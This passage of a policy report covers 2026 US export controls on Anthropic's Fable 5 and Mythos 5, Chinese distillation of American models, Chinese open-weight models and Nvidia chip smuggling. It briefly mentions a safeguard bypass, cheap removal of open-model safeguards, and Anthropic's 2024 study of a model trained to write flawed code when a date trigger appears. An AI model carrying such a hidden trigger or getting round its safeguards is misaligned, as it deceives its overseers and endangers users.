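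It was an "is informed" letter, the same tool that BIS had used to restrict the H20. Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model. This included its foreign employees in the United States, because export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios reported that when Amodei realised this and called Lutnick back, Lutnick said it was the goal.

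Commerce acted about a day after Jassy's call. In the Megaspeed case, according to unnamed officials, it took six months to act after Trump first approved action. A letter needs no committee vote, Beijing had no reason to retaliate for a restriction on an American company, and Bessent and Lutnick agreed. The order also helped Lutnick, whose standing in the White House had been low. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem."

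### A new use of export law

News Times (2026) reported that the letter gave no reason for the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that the letter cited: the section of the 2018 export control law that covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. BIS had never before used these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

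Commerce also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's long-standing advice. If this June theory was right, BIS could have controlled rented chips in the same way in November. It regulated the use of the chips instead, perhaps because its lawyers doubted that courts would accept the theory.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Now that Commerce has lifted the order, a court has less reason to rule on whether it was legal, so Commerce could make the same claim again.

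### What officials feared

Officials told Anthropic that they had acted because of the bypass. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws. It later reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its product, but a group of cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem.

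The bypass is also a poor explanation for restricting Mythos 5, which few people could use and which had fewer safeguards to get round. Worry about Chinese access fits better. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of those with access to an earlier Mythos model, and the administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Other press accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. A source close to Anthropic said the AI company quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, Anthropic also says that officials didn't mention Chinese access when they discussed the controls.

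Accounts of other agencies' views are incomplete, but they show less division than there was over chips. Bessent told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, later defended the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). But Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). If so, either some officials changed their minds within days or officials had disagreed from the start.

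CAISI, Commerce's testing unit, has the least clear position. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true if CAISI thought well of the safeguards in general but still wanted Anthropic to close this particular gap.

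### Why Commerce lifted the controls

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found suitable safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models.

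By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to the law firm Steptoe, the company had also agreed to search its own products for weaknesses, involve the government in planning later releases and report misuse. It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. That could improve official estimates of China's lag by including unreleased American models in the comparison.

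R Street, a free-market think tank, overstates the case when it argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because a developer can cut off access to a model that runs only on servers it controls. Anthropic cut off every user within hours, which no chipmaker could do with chips already in China. It is harder to cut off only the users the controls target, since a foreigner can use an American's account or hide behind an American internet address.

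The other way around the controls is to use a substitute model. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Mythos 5 and matched it on Britain's new hacking tests. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't have to bypass any safeguards, and each successful attack cost about $42, Martin reported. Judging by those tests, even a permanent ban on foreign access to Mythos 5 would have kept comparable abilities from foreigners for only about four months. That delay can still be useful if companies use it to repair their software, but the June order also took Mythos 5 away from the companies doing the repairs.

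It also conflicted with the administration's other policies. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, told Axios that it showed the strategy behind the government's programme for exporting American AI was no longer relevant to decision makers (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). He also mocked the administration for wanting to sell AI chips to China but keep Britain from using American models (Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026)).

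### How distillation works

A Chinese developer that can use an American model, openly or through a false account, can also use its answers to train a model of its own, a technique called distillation. To make its model better at programming, for example, the developer could send programming problems to the American model, save the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones, instead of paying engineers to write thousands of worked solutions. The developer never sees the American model's trained parameters and doesn't need to break into the American company's computers.

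Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Defense One (2026). The same month, OpenAI told the House China committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models.

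Anthropic's figures help explain why distillation is hard to stop:

16,000,000 exchanges / 24,000 accounts = about 667 exchanges per account

An ordinary programmer could send that many requests in a few weeks, so the model's developer has to look for signs that thousands of accounts are acting together, such as paying in the same way or asking similar questions.

The figures don't show how much the Chinese companies gained. Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million answers would contain 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. That is too little to supply a model's general knowledge, but a model could still have learned valuable skills from the answers, such as how to work through a long programming task, because developers teach those skills late in training with much smaller sets of good examples.

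### The evidence and the replies

The White House adopted the companies' accusation on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, wrote in a memo that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The entities used proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios did not name any companies in the memo.

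A day later, the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats around the world to raise the issue with foreign governments. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and was partly meant to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up" by the US government, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. The Nightly's *US issues global warning over allegations China is stealing intellectual property* reported that the department also sent a separate message to Beijing.

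The evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models is much better than the evidence that distillation was important to their progress. American developers can see the suspicious accounts in their own records, and several have reported similar campaigns. But they compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the records. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, concedes that public evidence doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer. The White House says it has its own information but hasn't published it.

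Kratsios also wrote that distilled models don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). That would be consistent with the wider gap on private tests, though the gap could have other causes.

DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on material from the web and didn't intentionally use data generated by OpenAI. This doesn't rule out training on ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online, and it doesn't address Anthropic's later accusation. Moonshot and MiniMax didn't immediately respond to questions about the cable. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "baseless allegations". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about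 China's open models.

The dispute over how much distillation contributes to China's progress affects the case for chip controls. If it contributes a lot, the controls may be working better than China's small lag behind the US suggests, and stopping distillation would widen that lag. If it contributes little, Chinese developers are doing well with few chips, and better policing of accounts won't hold them back.

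### Sharing information, blacklisting and sanctions

| Response | Who would act | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Share threat information | White House and AI companies | Promised in the April memo |
| Publish a list of offenders | Executive branch | In a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April |
| Add offenders to the Entity List | Commerce and the End-User Review Committee | Possible under existing law |
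| Freeze assets and block transactions | Treasury | Possible under existing law; Bessent threatened sanctions in July |

Sharing information takes fewer resources than any other response. If OpenAI closes a network of false accounts and tells Anthropic how it recognised them, Anthropic can search for the same pattern. Companies share little so far, partly because their lawyers worry that cooperating with competitors could break antitrust law. Just Security recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassure companies in writing, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. Even if companies share everything they find, the people who run these networks can open new accounts, and companies that make sign-up too difficult will lose real customers.

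The House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would give the government 180 days to determine who has carried out such attacks and who supplies the false accounts. The End-User Review Committee would then vote on whether to blacklist them and some of their affiliates. Sanctions would be optional, which Just Security considers an advantage because a president can offer not to impose them if the companies stop. But Commerce already had the power to blacklist DeepSeek and reportedly held off to avoid antagonising China, so optional sanctions may also never be imposed. The public list of those identified would at least let people see if the government did not act.

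Blacklisting also has a poor record against model developers. Zhipu, which makes Z.ai's GLM models, is on the Entity List but still released GLM-5.3, which CAISI found to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The listing may have slowed Zhipu down, but it restricts only what the company can receive. It doesn't stop Zhipu from publishing a model or a reseller from passing on Claude's answers.

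Sanctions would be harsher and would give Treasury more power, since it runs them and wouldn't have to wait for Commerce. They could cut a developer off from American banks, cloud companies and paying customers, but they could also hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese models. Neither tool would undo what has already spread, because once one developer has distilled an American model and published the result, others can learn from the copy without opening an account with Anthropic or OpenAI.

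### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in the United States. They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Their five findings were:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
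2. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and no American open model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms are helping to supply training data.
4. Beijing supports open models as a deliberate way to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for them.
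5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The chairmen grouped their recommendations under five aims:

- build an American alternative
- find out which models are running
- share threat information and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit extraction
- set durable rules and work with allies

The second finding is the least controversial. Independent measurements also show the best American open model well behind the best Chinese one. The third finding is stronger than the public evidence supports, though the chairmen also received classified briefings.

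The fourth resembles Jensen Huang's argument for selling chips to China, with the countries reversed. But dependence is weaker here, because a company that has downloaded a model keeps it even if Beijing later restricts foreign access, as it has reportedly considered. The company would lose the next version but could switch to a competitor's model.

On the fifth, a model could in principle behave well until a particular phrase or date triggers harmful behavior. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that this is possible by training a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Nobody has shown publicly that a leading Chinese model contains such a trigger, but the researchers' result suggests that testers could easily miss one.

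The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove. They acknowledge that a model is harder to trace, because anyone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. They also write that the US can no longer assume it has a safe six-month lead in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is Zhipu's model, which matched an American one from five months earlier. CAISI estimated a similar lag in cybersecurity, about four months, for Zhipu's previous GLM model, so the chairmen differ from CAISI mainly over how safe a lead of a few months is.

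Executive agencies have mostly issued warnings. CAISI publishes test results, State has cautioned other governments about distilled models, and the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency released a joint advisory in September that the chairmen drew on. The chairmen see Chinese models as a commercial dependency that the government should act to reduce.

### Procurement bans and the case for open models

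A government can most easily control what its own staff use. Many Western and some Asian governments have barred officials from using DeepSeek, usually because of concerns about data privacy. In the United States, Commerce Department bureaus banned it from government devices in March 2025, and the defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove AI from DeepSeek and certain other Chinese developers.

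Such bans work well against an app that sends users' data to China. They also reduce the chance that an agency relies on a model with a hidden flaw. They are less effective when a contractor adapts a Chinese model and sells it inside a product with an American name. The Pentagon's coming ban on indirect purchases from listed Chinese military companies may not help, because it isn't clear how it would apply to a free download of Alibaba's Qwen. To enforce a ban, officials would need suppliers to declare which models their products contain, and they would have trouble checking those declarations.

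A ban on use also doesn't stop attackers. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, a hacker who breached several of South Korea's largest financial institutions in September and October 2026 used a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download such a model, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Even if Washington persuaded Beijing to stop future releases, neither government could recall the copies already in circulation.

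The case for open models also rests on users' ability to download them. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can examine it in ways that the developer of a closed model wouldn't allow. A downloaded Chinese model doesn't by itself send data to China. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open models for danger rather than restricting them, and Trump's July 2025 AI plan encouraged American companies to release more of them.

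No supplier or government can switch off a downloaded model. In June 2026 Trump ordered that vendors must get the government's approval before disabling any AI system American forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Within weeks the Commerce Department had cut off Fable 5 for everyone else. European officials complained to Semafor about their new dependence on decisions in Washington. Using an open model, including a Chinese one, is an obvious way to reduce that dependence.

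The chairmen propose building competitive American open models. This would address dependence on China, but it is hard to reconcile with the June order. Export rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has published, so China's armed forces could obtain an American open model as capable as Mythos 5 on the day of its release.

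## Catching chip smugglers: priorities and capacity

On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China. Trump said the same day that he would let China buy the H200. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported the two announcements together.

Commerce officials say they have too few investigators to catch chip smugglers. Some former employees say the department's leaders held back the investigators they had.

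### How investigators build a case

A case usually starts with a lead, such as a tip from a competitor, a bank's report of an odd payment or a shipment that is too heavy for its description. The table shows who controls each later step. The figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* and cover all goods, not only chips, for the year ending September 2025.

| Step | Who controls it | What they can do alone | Fiscal year 2025 |
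|---|---|---|---|
| Following up a lead | BIS and customs officers | Hold a suspicious shipment | 705 detentions by BIS |
| End-use check | BIS, mostly through officers at US embassies | Ask to see the goods at the buyer's site | 1,840 checks in 73 countries |
| Investigation | BIS agents | Demand records, seize goods, send warnings | 232 seizures, 455 warning letters |
| Civil penalty | BIS | Fine a company or agree a settlement | 53 actions, $108 million |
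| Criminal case | Justice Department | Bring charges in court | 65 convictions |

Suppose a Malaysian company says it has installed 1,000 H200s, but a BIS officer who visits finds only 200. BIS can add the company to its Unverified List, which makes exporters take extra precautions. If BIS expects another violation soon, it can also issue a temporary denial order without a vote by other departments, cutting the company off from American exports for up to 180 days. Proving that the other 800 chips went to China is much harder, because investigators would need shipping and bank records from several countries and help from foreign police.

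BIS can generally impose a civil penalty without proving that the company knew it was breaking the rules. Prosecutors have to prove that knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, so a careless seller is more likely to pay a fine than go to prison. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, but the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations can investigate smuggling without the Commerce Department's permission.

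David Peters (2026), who heads enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that civil penalties are too low. The maximum is about $374,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is higher. He put the maximum for illegal arms exports at about $1.2 million. But the fine for a chip sale can already exceed that if the chips are worth more than $600,000, the price of about 22 H200s at $27,000 each. Collecting the fine from a shell company is probably a bigger problem than the legal maximum.

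### The main prosecutions

Operation Gatekeeper targeted the smuggling network announced in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company had pleaded guilty that October, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $27,000 each, that would be about 6,000 chips. More than $50 million of the funding came from China.

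Prosecutors allege that the smugglers used front buyers who said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. At American warehouses, people working for Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly recruited people to inspect the chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026.

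| Case | Announced | Goods | Route | Charges or pleas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | Nvidia chips, including H100s | Singapore and Malaysia | Charges against two people |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against four people |
| Gatekeeper, Texas | December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | American warehouses to China and Hong Kong | Two guilty pleas, charges against two more people |
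| Super Micro, New York | March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers | Companies in Southeast Asia | Charges against three people |

The Super Micro case is about 16 times as large as Gatekeeper by value, and BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. One of the three defendants, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the server maker and sat on its board, which made him one of the people best placed to stop the alleged smuggling.

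Gatekeeper involved about 6,000 chips, equal to about 4% of the think tank estimate of 140,000 smuggled in 2024.

### What prosecutors and the White House said about the same chip

Nicholas Ganjei, the chief federal prosecutor in Houston, called the chips in the Gatekeeper case "the building blocks of AI superiority" and integral to modern military uses. "The country that controls these chips will control AI technology", he said, and that country "will control the future". His office's version of the Justice Department release called them "among the most advanced GPUs ever developed". (GPUs are the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI.)

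In April 2026 Lutnick defended H200 sales to China by telling senators that the chip was less advanced than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. He described relations with China as a "delicate balance". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, replied that the chips were still "incredibly powerful".

Both sides described the H200 accurately, since it trails Blackwell but beats anything China makes, yet they drew different conclusions. If control of these chips decides who controls AI, selling them openly is worse than letting a few thousand be smuggled. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of nearly 150 times as many as Gatekeeper involved. A licence lets officials choose the buyer and set conditions, which they can't do with smuggled chips, but it doesn't change the power of the chips, which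 was the basis of Ganjei's argument.

Lutnick also said it was his "understanding" that China had been unable to get H200s from the United States, although agents from his department had helped investigate Gatekeeper, a case in which smuggled chips reached China. He may have meant legal sales, which had not yet begun.

The smuggling is still illegal after the change of policy, because the crime is exporting without a licence. But the change could help defence lawyers argue for shorter sentences, since the government now approves sales of the same chip to Chinese companies.

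### Staff and money

Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that his investigators had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The figures below come from his testimony, Peters's testimony, and Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

| | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
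| Enforcement posts | | 299 | 669 |
| Officers abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

Twelve officers at embassies did roughly 1,620 end-use checks in 2025, about 88% of the total. That is about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days. An officer with that workload can count servers but has little time to find out who is using them.

BIS as a whole shrank while its enforcement budget grew. Its headcount fell by 101, or 19%, between 2024 and April 2026, according to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report. Many of the departures, including that of the director responsible for chip licensing, were from the unit that writes rules and reviews licences. A person familiar with the bureau said many of those who left were disgruntled workers who didn't want to change how they did their jobs.

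Those departures also affect smuggling cases, because investigators need engineers to confirm that a seized item required a licence. BIS asked for 38 more technical specialists for this reason. Several people told Bloomberg that the office responsible for working with allies on export controls was empty, which may make it harder to get help from countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

Slow licensing is weaker evidence of a staff shortage than critics suggest. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out that the average license application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. But BIS puts the average for 2024 at 60 days, so nearly all of the slowdown came before Trump returned to office and the staff left.

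The GAO, Congress's watchdog, found that funding for BIS roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term plan for the workforce it needed.

### Lack of means or lack of will?

The former Commerce officials who spoke to CBS News in November 2026 described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported more specific allegations on 3 December. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to an extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." Investigators reportedly became so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

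Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

Bloomberg's April report lends some support to the claim of micromanagement. Several people said that Kessler insisted on being able to block nearly every licence and that Lutnick often demanded the final word, even on staff travel. A person familiar with the bureau said the account of Lutnick's involvement was false. The report came out seven months before the scandal over Huang, so its sources weren't joining the criticism that followed.

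BIS investigations led to 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024. A shortage of investigators should slow every kind of case, so if dozens of chip investigations stalled in 2025, a lack of staff can't be the whole explanation. Chip cases may be harder than others, though, since the goods often pass through several countries and a shell company can disappear within weeks.

The money BIS collects in penalties, which it prefers to cite, is a poor measure of its effort because one case can make up most of a year's civil penalties. Total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Civil penalties made up $108 million of the 2025 total, and $95 million of that came from one company, Cadence, for exporting chip design software and hardware. In July, Kessler said that civil penalties in 2026 had already doubled the 2025 civil total. A $252 million settlement with Applied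 Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, is enough to account for that increase.

Commerce didn't stop investigating chip smuggling altogether, since BIS agents worked on the Gatekeeper case and jointly led the Super Micro investigation. But both cases are consistent with the former officials' allegation, because the Justice Department was involved in each. Civil cases are a better test, since Commerce can finish them by itself. The three that Kessler listed in July concerned chipmaking equipment, design software, and car software and electronics, not AI chips. That fits the allegation, although civil cases can take years and some chip cases may not be ready.

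Lutnick and Kessler both asked Congress for hundreds more agents, which suggests they wanted at least some enforcement. However, more agents don't help if their superiors stop them from finishing cases, and a staff shortage doesn't easily explain the 13 months without a new blacklisting. The reported halt to the Megaspeed investigation is weaker evidence of a lack of will, because the Justice Department had asked for the pause.

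BIS's lack of resources is therefore well documented, but the case that it also lacks the will to pursue smugglers rests partly on former employees whose names and motives are mostly unknown. BIS's files could settle much of the question by showing when it opened each chip case, when work stopped and who ordered it to stop. Senators can ask Lutnick about this on 17 December, and the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

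### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026, its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

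He said that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or planning to, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He didn't admit that Nvidia had broken the law, but his statement covered only what Nvidia believed, and the legal definition of knowledge is broader.

Huang's answers about Megaspeed show why the difference matters. He said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating the company. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after inspections of its data centres suggested that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Yet when Warren accused him of lying about diversion, Huang replied that he had believed Megaspeed was not sending chips to China. Investigators will want to know what Nvidia sold to Megaspeed after he heard about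 the investigation, and what checks it made before those sales.

Huang's main defence was that Nvidia can't control what happens to its chips after they leave the company. Server makers, resellers and cloud companies all handle them, and he called the supply chain "very complicated", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press, like everyone else. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, said she couldn't tell whether this was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence".

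### Checking where a chip is

Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. The simplest way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

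maximum distance = (time for the reply in milliseconds / 2) × 200 km

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than the fibre allows, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Singapore.

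The method can fail in several ways:

- Someone extracts the secret key and puts it in a computer in Singapore, which answers while the chip works in China.
- The owner disconnects the chip or removes the software. The seller then knows that the chip is missing, but not where it is.
- The nearest server is too far away to tell one side of a border from the other.
- A Chinese company rents the chip without moving it, so the location is correct but the user isn't permitted.

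Even an imperfect check would help BIS decide where to send its few officers abroad. If 100 of the 1,000 chips in a data centre don't respond, an officer knows to visit that data centre first.

The Chip Security Act, as Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips and make sellers report any that had moved. Nvidia has objected to building controls into its hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that back doors and "kill switches", which let someone disable a chip remotely, would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. The hacking argument is strong against a kill switch but weaker against a location check, which only reports where a chip is. The commercial worry about trust is more serious, since Beijing had already questioned Nvidia about supposed back doors in the H20.

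Nvidia has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. It announced optional monitoring software in December 2025, and a year later it planned to make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026). A company that makes tracking a condition of sale can refuse to supply a customer whose chips stop sending data, without waiting for a new law. But it would be checking on its own customers, and would lose revenue by cutting them off.

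### Rewards, budgets and customer checks

Smugglers rely on warehouse workers, drivers and accountants, any of whom could report them. The Justice Department already pays whistleblowers in some corporate cases and has updated its programme to encourage reports of trade and national security violations, according to Mondaq's *2025 in review*. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would create a programme at BIS to pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected. A tip that led to a fine as large as Applied Materials' would earn $25 million to $76 million.

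Because whistleblower rewards are a share of the fine collected, they work best against large companies that can pay and are less useful against shell companies with no money. They would also bring in more leads, and BIS already has more than it can follow up.

Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves. Mollenkamp reports in *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* that BIS asked for 290 new agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million. In fiscal 2025, the enforcement unit cost $87 million and its cases produced about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But about a third of that came from Cadence, so 290 more agents wouldn't necessarily bring in money at the same rate. Fines are also the wrong goal if the purpose is to keep chips out of China, because an agent who stops a shipment before it leaves may prevent more harm than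 one who wins a large settlement years later.

Stricter duties on sellers would shift some of the work from BIS to the companies. BIS issued guidance on spotting diversion in May 2025, and the 2026 rules added checks for H200 buyers and large rentals. In her letter, Warren cited a Politico report that Commerce had dropped plans for tighter guidance to chipmakers on China in June 2026. If the report is right, a lack of money is unlikely to explain the decision, since guidance costs far less than hiring agents.

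Nvidia has a point that it can't follow every chip, but it can choose which server makers and cloud companies to supply and require them to report their customers. The Super Micro case shows the limits of relying on those companies. If prosecutors are right, a co-founder of the server maker was helping to hide the real buyers, and a know-your-customer rule would have made him responsible for checks he had reason to falsify.
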